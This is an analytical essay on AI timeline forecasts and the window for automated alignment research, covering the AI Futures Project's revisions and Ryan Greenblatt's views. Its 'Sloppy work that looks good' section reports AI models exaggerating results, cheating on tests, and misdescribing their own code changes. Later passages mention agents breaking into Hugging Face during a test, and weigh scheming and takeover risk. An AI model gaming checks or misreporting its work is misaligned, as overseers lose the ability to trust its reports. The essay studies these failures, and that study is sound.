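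titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it didn't match the past, either in METR's time horizons or in how much AI had plausibly been helping researchers. This exposed a bug. As AI improves, the model raises the multiplier from its current value to the value for a superhuman coder. In an example where it starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The model therefore credited AI with far too much help in the years before the superhuman coder. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

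Fixing the bug made the superexponential version fit past time horizons much better and the exponential version fit them worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was luck, since nobody had tested the model against past data before publishing it. It also agrees with titotal that many curves fit the existing data and imply very different futures.

Another concession concerned how the parts of the RE-Bench method fit together. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, and it reached their target score of 1.5 in 2026. They had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, so the curve was almost certain to pass the target. Lifland's simulation then used a much wider range of dates, from September 2025 to January 2031, which he based more on his judgement than on the curve.

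Comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, led to the largest correction, which Lifland made in May 2025. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though new ideas become harder to find. Correcting this delayed Lifland's median date under the time-horizon method by 13 months. He also let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons instead of deciding at the start of each simulation whether it would occur, which added five months. Together with some smaller changes and the later bug fix, these revisions moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

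The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, and considers corrections of this size normal in a new field. In its view, people who refuse to use a model still have to guess. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is implicitly betting on when AI will transform the job market. This is a reasonable defence of publishing an uncertain model, but the model's output is still not much more reliable than the judgements that went into it. The first model's dates moved by more than two years when others checked it.

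### Coding, research taste and the intelligence explosion

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. The first stage, which ends with the automated coder, still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. Progress in the model therefore slows if companies can't keep adding chips and researchers at the same rate, and speeds up as AI does more of the research.

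The second stage automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, now defined as an AI whose taste matches the best human's. The definition no longer requires it to work 30 times as fast. How long this stage takes depends on how much automated coding helps when chips for experiments are scarce, how good the AI's taste is at the start, and how quickly that taste improves.

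In the third stage, AI does all the research. More coding ability helps less and less, because the company has a limited supply of chips for experiments. Takeoff is usually fastest when better research taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity", and it requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In Davidson's model, much the same condition applies to software research as a whole.

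The group now thinks this is less likely than it did in April 2025. In the first takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. The main reason for the change is that the group lowered its estimate of how quickly taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. Growth in the number of chips, which the first takeoff model left out, can also lead to superintelligence without such a feedback loop, though more slowly.

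With every input at its median and superexponential growth in both, the new model also moves the superhuman coder from January 2027, the old time-horizon method's date, to December 2031. About two of the five years come from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. These reflect Johnson's point about diminishing returns, the bug that titotal found, and a more cautious view of partly automated research. Slower growth in chips and staff adds about a year, and so does counting the compute that experiments need. Revised inputs, mostly about time horizons, account for the rest. titotal's main complaint, about the superexponential curve, had the least effect because the median case still uses one. Kokotajlo found that a purely exponential curve would delay his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. In 2026 the group added methods based on coding uplift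 and company revenue, which made its forecasts less dependent on the shape of the curve.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model omits AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. By his estimates, the window between the two milestones would probably last more than a year.

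A window that opens early would probably be shorter. Among the simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have research speeding up at least as sharply as in the first takeoff model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this link, because if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on the arrival of the automated coder, and he didn't expect much evidence on this within the following year.

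In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to simulate the training run of the leading AI. Earlier versions applied software improvements to the company's best AI immediately, but in practice a company has to train an AI before it can benefit from most of them. The change makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

Even with this change, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought the model might be missing other steps that have to happen one after another. He gave a 25% probability that such a bottleneck would make it take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. This is a modest allowance for the limit that Amdahl's law describes. The group also said that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

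## How the AI Futures Project changed its dates in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, and by August it was back to November 2028. Lifland's dates were later throughout but moved in the same directions. These are the two men's medians since the publication of *AI 2027*:

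| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: coding automated | Kokotajlo: AI matches top experts | Lifland: coding automated | Lifland: AI matches top experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early or mid-2032 | January 2035 |
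| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | November 2028 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The dates up to January 2026 come mostly from a history that the AI Futures Project compiled to correct press reports. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that its medians for top-expert AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the April dates in those columns are calculated from the January dates. The November 2028 date comes from a reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page in the AI Futures Project's comments.

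A superintelligence would also match the top experts, so neither man's median for superintelligence can be earlier than these dates. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland recalled that when they began drafting the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AGI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

The coding milestone changed between the first row and the fourth. Lifland's original 2030 date was for the superhuman coder, and his later dates are for the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project considers somewhat easier to reach. His move from 2030 to 2032 therefore understates how much later he had come to expect coding automation. In April 2026 his date was 2030 again, but for the easier milestone, so he still expected coding automation later than he had at first.

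### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

The group's forecasts moved later in 2025 mostly because of its own modelling. In July, Lifland moved his median for top-expert AI from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections that critics had prompted and because of "downlift", the possibility that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August after talking to Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. In December, the group's new model lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. According to the AI Futures Project, improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

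Lifland moved the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, even though his intuition was that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away. He thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning since 2024 and couldn't keep up that pace once it took up most of their training compute.

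The slowdown hadn't happened by April 2026. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one year.

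Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. If ten doublings were still to come, shortening each by six weeks would save another 15 months. The total of 21 months is close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's date moved, but this rough calculation assumes a simple exponential, which the actual model doesn't use.

Growing AI revenue was another reason for the group to expect coding automation sooner. In December, Kokotajlo had written that he would shorten his timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. By early February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.

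The August revision was much smaller. Kokotajlo's distribution also seems to have narrowed, because the reader who quoted his page noted that his probability of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. His most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, put a 60% probability on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered both figures by about ten points from the model's results, which seemed too confident.

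Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in all its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had been unclear about this earlier, because its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The earlier rows of the table therefore mix forecasts that allow for such delays with forecasts that don't. Someone who expects a government to slow AI down would expect later dates than those in the last row.

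### Whether the window became longer

If the alignment window opens when AI automates coding, the 2026 revisions mainly made it start earlier and barely changed its length. Between January and April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their medians for the automated coder and for top-expert AI about a year and a half earlier, which leaves people less time to prepare. Kokotajlo's two medians stayed about a year apart. Lifland's were two and a half to three years apart in January and about three years apart in April.

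The larger change in Lifland's gap between the coding milestone and top-expert AI had come in 2025. In April, he added one year to his date for the superhuman coder to get his date for top-expert AI. By January 2026, his gap was more than twice as long, partly because the new model has slower takeoffs and partly because the automated coder arrives earlier than the superhuman coder would. With his inputs, the model implied a gap of about five and a half years, which he halved to allow for AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

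These gaps between median dates aren't the median times between the milestones. For Kokotajlo's August forecast, according to the reader's comment, running the uplift-based version of the model with every input at its median gives an automated coder in November 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher seven months later, in June 2028. The medians across all simulations of that version are 13 months apart, at October 2027 and November 2028. The 80% intervals are also wide, running from November 2026 to May 2031 for the coder and from April 2027 to September 2036 for the researcher.

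The reader also asked Kokotajlo why his overall median for the superhuman researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. It would be odd for AI to master AI research last. The group has acknowledged that its model converts research ability into general ability very roughly, so a one-month difference means little. But the two dates suggest that by Carlsmith's standard, under which AI must match the best alignment researchers, the window would open at about the time top-expert AI arrives. Its length would depend on how soon superintelligence follows.

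Simulating training runs had slowed the model's takeoffs, but in August the group also had new evidence that this last stage might go faster. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was already as good as human experts at choosing research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Halstead also added a possible limit on the time from the automated coder to top-expert AI, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Each simulation had an equal chance of using a limit of two years, five years, ten years or none.

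### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August the group also began to use coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It now trusts this method more than forecasting from METR's time horizons, because the uplift at which a company would no longer need its engineers is easier to guess than the corresponding time horizon.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and the gain doubles every D months, then the time remaining is

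T = D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

The full model reaches it about seven months sooner with his inputs, partly because the doubling time gets shorter as AI takes over the last coding tasks.

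All three inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift. It is the bottom of a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR study, and METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7, but it covered all AI research labour, so his estimate for coding alone would presumably be higher.

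The doubling time depends mostly on the Anthropic surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 seven months later. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. The model staff were using in April, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower.

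The group accepts that the staff probably exaggerated, but points out that a bias would have to be growing to affect the trend much. This is true if staff always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but the starting gain is only 0.25, so even a small error in it could change the estimated trend a lot. If the true uplift had been 1.5 in the earlier survey, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5. Also, the earlier survey's figure is a median among especially heavy users of Claude Code, while the later survey's is a geometric mean.

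Other values that the group discusses give very different dates:

| Inputs | Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Time remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Greenblatt's estimate of current uplift | 1.7 | 20 | 5 months | 24 months | August 2028 |
| The full model's threshold | 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
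| Anthropic's survey, counted from April 2026 | 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months | January 2027 |
| METR's lowest figure | 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The threshold matters least, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The doubling time matters more, because the remaining time is proportional to it. With a doubling time of 3.5 months and Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an automated coder would arrive in about November 2027.

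One reader objected that making programmers faster isn't the same as replacing them. The best programmers might become far more than 32 times faster before any manager was ready to use the AI directly, or managers might stop using programmers long before the speedup reached 32 times. The reply in the comments was that AI is already taking over coding gradually, so the speedup is a reasonable guide to how much work is left to automate. This seems right for most of the transition, but whether an AI counts as an automated coder depends on the last few tasks, which may not follow the earlier trend.

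Halstead raised a problem that matters more for alignment, which is that companies may be unable to hand coding over to AI because they can't trust it to behave well or judge what is true. Such failures have already reduced uplift, so the uplift trend partly accounts for them. But if AI's technical skill improves faster than its trustworthiness, uplift could slow just when it should be accelerating. Alignment researchers would have the same reasons to distrust the AI, so the alignment window would also open later.

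### The revenue method

The group's other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The group had made a simpler version of this calculation in December, when leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, in six years, at the end of 2031.

The August version ties revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and guess how much the leading company will earn when it has just automated coding. Since the index was rising about 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year if the past relationship held. They expect growth to slow soon and use a median of five- to sevenfold.

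Revenue is easy to count but only loosely connected to what AI can do, because it also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its compute it uses to serve customers. Readers added that competition could keep revenue low as AI improved, and that sales to companies running pilot projects could raise it even if AI did not improve.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates they would produce, and took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate forecasts, because all three methods use the same model of compute and research. The group also concedes it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's results before he chose his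 own inputs.

### How fast reality is moving compared with AI 2027

The group also checks its dates by measuring how quickly the events in *AI 2027* are happening. It compares real figures, such as revenue and benchmark scores, with those in the scenario, estimates a relative speed for each, and combines the speeds. At a speed of 75%, something that takes nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality.

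The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its scenario. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the superhuman coder would arrive in about November 2027. The group gives mid-2027 for the automated coder, presumably because the scenario reaches this easier milestone before March 2027.

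Some of the rise may come from changes in the method. The group dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began grading public and internal AI separately. It also left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because there was too little data.

Combining all the measurements into one speed hides AI's uplift to research, the measurement most relevant to when AI can help with alignment research. The blog Second Thoughts published the criticism that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group estimated that revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but research uplift was at only 17%. It replies that its uplift figures look especially bad partly because it has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. That explains some of the shortfall, but it also means that the starting estimate in *AI 2027*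 was too high.

Other predictions can't be expressed as a speed. The group considers its description of early 2026, which centred on coding automation, very accurate. Its description of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI companies' projects and makes computing power a national priority, which it doesn't appear to have done. However, China's best models are about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the predicted six. The group also doesn't think Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security it predicted, because neither is secure against its own AI agents.

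This grading doesn't test the scenario's predictions about takeoff, because takeoff hasn't begun. Even if progress before takeoff runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, takeoff itself could last three months or ten years.

### AI 2040 and an extra decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived by default.

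While writing *AI 2027*, the group had tried to plan for such a long delay. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted a good ending that would still work if people couldn't solve alignment in two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required too much from international politics. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two published endings, the leading AI company gains only a few extra months by slowing down, and its solution happens to work. *AI 2040* assumes the political cooperation that the group had found hard to make believable.

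AI would have to do most of the alignment work in the added decade. In January, one of the group's forecasters wrote that they had a decent chance of getting an honest automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which would hopefully solve the rest of the problem fast enough. A long delay would give it much more time to do so. According to one reader's summary, the plan keeps AI at about the level of top human experts into the late 2030s. Carlsmith's strictest version of the window opens at that level, and the plan would keep it open for years.

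If AI made alignment research five times faster throughout the decade-long delay, the delay would add 50 years of work at the human pace. The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* allowed about six years of such work, on the same assumption that alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research. The delay would also give people time to check the work, learn from failures and repeat experiments.

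The plan slows algorithmic progress while the supply of chips keeps growing. Another reader said it aims to let alignment research get ahead of general AI research before the agreement breaks down. More chips should help, because automated researchers could run large experiments on existing models without making them more capable.

The abundance of chips is also the plan's main weakness. If someone discovered a much more efficient algorithm in 2035, far more computing power would be available to run it than if governments had restricted chips instead, and the window could close almost at once. One critic expected such a discovery and wanted governments to stop researchers from publishing work on better learning algorithms. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' claims about safety, though he was open to it with enough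 political support.

Someone at Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, preferred to limit chips, which would slow improvements in algorithms. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which would delay superintelligence for longer. Kokotajlo considers Plan S a serious proposal and thinks it might be better than Plan A. He suggested that a few more decades could leave the world better prepared if, for example, lie detectors that anyone could inspect were widely used, or companies had to prove that their AI was safe before building it.

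## Redwood Research on AI research speed-up and trust

An extra decade of automated alignment research is useful only if the AI does the research well. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts that AI will do so by default. He also expects AI progress to speed up enormously once AI can do all of AI research, which would leave people little time to fix the problem.

In 2025 Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that there was a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight, by 2033. His median forecast for the year after full automation was five to six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner assumed that human researchers make half an order of magnitude of progress a year, and at that pace the same progress would take them ten to twelve years.

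### Why he doubted Anthropic's 2027 date

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. Greenblatt responded in November 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, giving the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He found even that chance very concerning.

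He took "powerful AI" to include AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people could. Anthropic hadn't said what should happen on the way there, so he worked out a schedule himself. He took the one in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length and counted back from March 2027:

| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can do |
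|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | "Powerful AI" |

On this schedule, people would have almost no alignment window, because AI would take over research engineering only about three and a half months before powerful AI arrives, and the rest of AI research about a month before.

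Greenblatt expected progress over the next year or two to be three to four times slower than in the table, so that December 2026 would look like the table's March 2026. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed at 16-hour tasks about half the time. He guessed that for an AI company's own engineering work, the tasks would be half as long, or about one working day.

He also thought AI would have to help engineers a great deal before progress sped up much, estimating that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. AI could also take a long time to master the last few skills, because automating a company's engineering means beating its best people at their hardest tasks. In his experience, AI often needs more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. After that, he thought it might take another one to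 four years to reach powerful AI.

Redwood Research's November post also says that if AI made engineers about three times as fast by June 2026 and could usually do tasks that take several weeks, its author would move his median for full automation of AI research to around mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, with engineers 1.75 times as fast by December, he would move it slightly later.

Progress seems to have been faster than Greenblatt expected, though it's hard to say by how much. The time horizon METR measured had already reached about 12 hours by May 2026. By August, he estimated the uplift to all AI research labour at 1.7, so the uplift for engineers alone was probably already above 1.75. That month he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, about two years earlier than he had in 2025.

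### Four or five years of progress in one

Greenblatt gave the new dates in a debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. His median date for AI that can outperform people at any job is around 2033, but he would expect it within about a year of seeing AI fully automate AI research. The one-year figure is more useful for estimating the window, which probably lasts less than a year if it opens when AI can do all of AI research and closes when AI outperforms everyone at everything.

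His median estimate is that this stage would bring four or five years of AI progress in a single year. He says five years is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos took about a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, and in a software explosion better algorithms and data would have to substitute for all of that increase.

Greenblatt thinks a company using GPT-3's training compute today could build something moderately better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. So better methods alone have produced about three years of overall progress in the six years since GPT-3. He estimates that five years of AI progress on a fixed supply of chips would take very roughly eight years of algorithmic progress. The GPT-3 comparison suggests about ten years, although he says GPT-3 is a bit too old to be ideal for this estimate.

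If alignment research sped up as much as algorithmic research, the year after full automation would produce as much alignment work as humans would in about six to eight years. This estimate is an inference from his numbers, and he would probably consider it too high because he expects AI to be worse at safety research than at making AI more capable.

Patel doubted that AI could master AI research through training, because some of the work is hard to check. A company can reward a model for training a small network faster, but it can't as easily reward a new way of thinking about the whole problem, such as scaling laws. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics. He said that scaling laws take minutes to explain and that most progress comes from many small improvements. He was more worried that AI would lack practical intuition about experiments,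 especially very large ones that a company can run only a few times, but he expected it to gain enough of it from smaller experiments.

Patel then asked why progress hadn't been faster if good researchers matter so much. He said many people were trying to teach models to reason in 2022, but it worked only once companies had far more chips. Greenblatt agreed that compute had helped a lot, partly because it let researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings. He thought researchers who made fewer mistakes would have succeeded sooner. This is plausible but unproven, and Aschenbrenner relied on the same claim.

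They also disagreed about where recent progress came from. Patel gave much of the credit to human experts, who write tasks and examples for AI to learn from, and pointed to a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which supplies such data. An AI improving itself might have no substitute for these experts. Greenblatt guessed that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and thought that losing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't have made a huge difference. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He's right that something can be important even if it's a small share of spending. Greenblatt's better argument is that AI already writes many of the training tasks, and that companies have mainly got better at knowing which tasks to write.

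Finally, Patel questioned whether skills from these tasks would carry over to running a company or persuading a politician. Greenblatt expects them to, because AI companies can train AI to pick up unfamiliar situations quickly. He added that it might not matter much if they didn't, because AI that was superb at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world even if it was bad at politics.

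By the end, Patel was more inclined to expect a large speed-up but still unsure about five years of progress in one year. If the skills carry over less well than Greenblatt expects, takeoff will be slower. But AI that learns only what people can easily check would also be worse at alignment research, so people might not gain much from the extra time.

### Sloppy work that looks good

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes Greenblatt's experience using AI for difficult research, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They often cheated on very hard tasks, and on some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

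Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that a user could interrupt it. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model said the old versions were there for compatibility with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it replied that it had not.

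Another time he had several AIs try to maximise a score, then asked a model to merge their approaches. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging model admitted this as soon as he asked, but he had already wasted time improving the result.

Greenblatt suspects that training taught these models habits that make their work look successful, because companies often can't tell good work from work that only looks good. He doesn't think the models are secretly pursuing their own goals. The habits are weakest in ordinary programming, where tests quickly expose failures, and worst where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. On conceptual questions, he found that the models barely seemed to try.

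The evidence is mostly one person's experience, and he admits that he uses AI in unusual ways, often leaving many copies to work on their own on projects near the limit of their ability. But automated alignment research would look more like his projects than a typical programming session. He also thinks Anthropic's published assessments made the two models sound better behaved than he found them. Anthropic called their successor, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model yet, but it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to.

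A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* pointed out that current AIs don't plan how to hide their mistakes, usually admit them when asked, and don't try to influence the world beyond their assigned task, for example by steering money to causes they like. Another commenter suspected that AIs would subvert their own training if they could. In the post, Greenblatt also found that the models mostly told the truth when asked. But people have to know what to ask, and they often won't when the research is new to them.

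Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewers often accepted the first AI's flattering account of it. Checks that Greenblatt designed himself solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

### What this does to the alignment window

The most direct effect is that AI becomes useful later for the research that most needs its help. AI can already help with experiments that people can check, but Greenblatt expects its bad behavior to slow safety research more than capabilities research. In April 2026 he thought the difference was modest but would grow, because companies would first fix the failures that cost them money. For example, they might collect good training data only for capabilities research, which would do little for conceptual safety work.

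Sloppiness also shortens the period when AI is useful for safety research but not yet too dangerous to rely on. Greenblatt thinks that the chance of an AI scheming, and the damage it could do, depend mostly on its general ability, while its usefulness also depends on whether it really tries. A company that relies on a careless model therefore takes a greater risk than if it used a weaker but more careful model that does as much good safety research.

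This table combines his statements from November 2025 and from April and August 2026 about what he expects AI to contribute at each level of speed-up and how far he would trust it. He has never set this out in one place. The safety work in the second row is an inference from his description of the usual plan, in which AI takes over large parts of safety research before people hand over the rest.

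| Stage | Speed-up | AI's part in safety research | How far he would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2026 | AI research labour 1.7 times as productive | Experiments and coding that people can check | Often misleading about its work, but usually honest when asked |
| AI speeds up engineers more than 5 times | At 10 times, AI progress is about 70% faster | Large parts of the research, with people still in charge | If it is misaligned, there is a substantial risk of sabotage |
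| AI fully automates AI research | 4 to 5 years of progress in the next year | Nearly all of it, including research people can't judge | Sloppy work is the likeliest problem, but he also worries about scheming |
| AI far more capable than that | – | All of it | Very worried about scheming |

Greenblatt calls the situation he expects around full automation "Slopolis". The AI is highly capable, but in areas that people can't easily check, it produces poor work that looks good, possibly without detecting its flaws. He thinks AI will likely by then have gained a memory or a way of thinking that people can't read, which would make him more worried about scheming.

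He thinks people will soon have to hand safety research over to AI completely, because once AI reaches a certain level, their only other good option will be to buy a lot more time. If the first AIs to take over this research are careful and aligned, each generation could make the next one safer. If they are sloppy, they may miss problems in their successors and report that everything is fine. People could then lose the chance to fix those problems without noticing, even if no AI was scheming.

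The problem may be temporary. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone, even on tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as working out how to align a superintelligence.

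### Whether punishing bad behaviour makes AI trustworthy

Patel was more hopeful about training. He said that parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and most children grow up honest instead of becoming better thieves. He argued that companies have even more control over an AI, because they can test millions of copies and adjust the model directly. He added that Anthropic's models had generally done better on the company's alignment tests as it trained them more.

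Greenblatt replied that children are born with social instincts, and that AI gets far more practice at earning rewards than any child does. Punishing the cheating that people catch teaches an AI to behave better, but training still reinforces the cheating they miss. He doesn't know which effect will be stronger. He would be more worried if test results were getting worse, but he thinks AI probably recognises most of the tests.

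Since early 2025 he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this had roughly happened until a recent rise in bad behaviour, which he hadn't expected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more than GPT-5.5 in several ways, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The rise counts against the idea that companies are steadily solving the problem, though it's too recent to show a new trend.

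Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at about 35% or 40%. In his most likely timeline, misalignment becomes very alarming around 2029. Patel accepted that cheating could become very destructive but didn't think takeover was likely. He expected smaller disasters to come first, perhaps with many deaths, and hoped they would force companies to solve alignment before going further. Greenblatt thought this was possible, but he also thought companies might train away the visible symptoms and believe they had fixed the cause. Or the United States and China might each know that the problem remained and carry on because of the other.

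He also wouldn't be shocked if fairly ordinary work were enough to make AI well aligned by the time it took over AI research. People would still need to be able to slow down. He imagines honest, careful AIs taking over safety research and then reporting that they can't align their successors in the time available.

### Older models and Plans A to D

Companies might partly get around this by continuing to use models they already understand. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt argues that AI near today's level may still matter for safety research after much stronger AI exists, because weaker models are more likely to be trustworthy. A model that isn't capable enough to scheme successfully today won't become more capable when its developer builds a better one, so it may still be safe to use for alignment research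 after the newest AI has become too dangerous to rely on.

The period could therefore be longer than the time between two milestones suggests, at least for some kinds of work. A company could run an enormous number of copies of an old model on experiments, or have them check a newer model's results. But Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that he couldn't rely on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for hard conceptual research, even though they are unlikely to be scheming, and running more copies wouldn't give them better judgement. Making today's models work more carefully may therefore be more valuable than it looks, because people might still be using models of about that ability when it matters most.

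The time available for safety work depends on politics as well as technology. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible situations by the political will to deal with misalignment and the lead time available for safety work. *AI 2040* calls its ten-year international slowdown Plan A.

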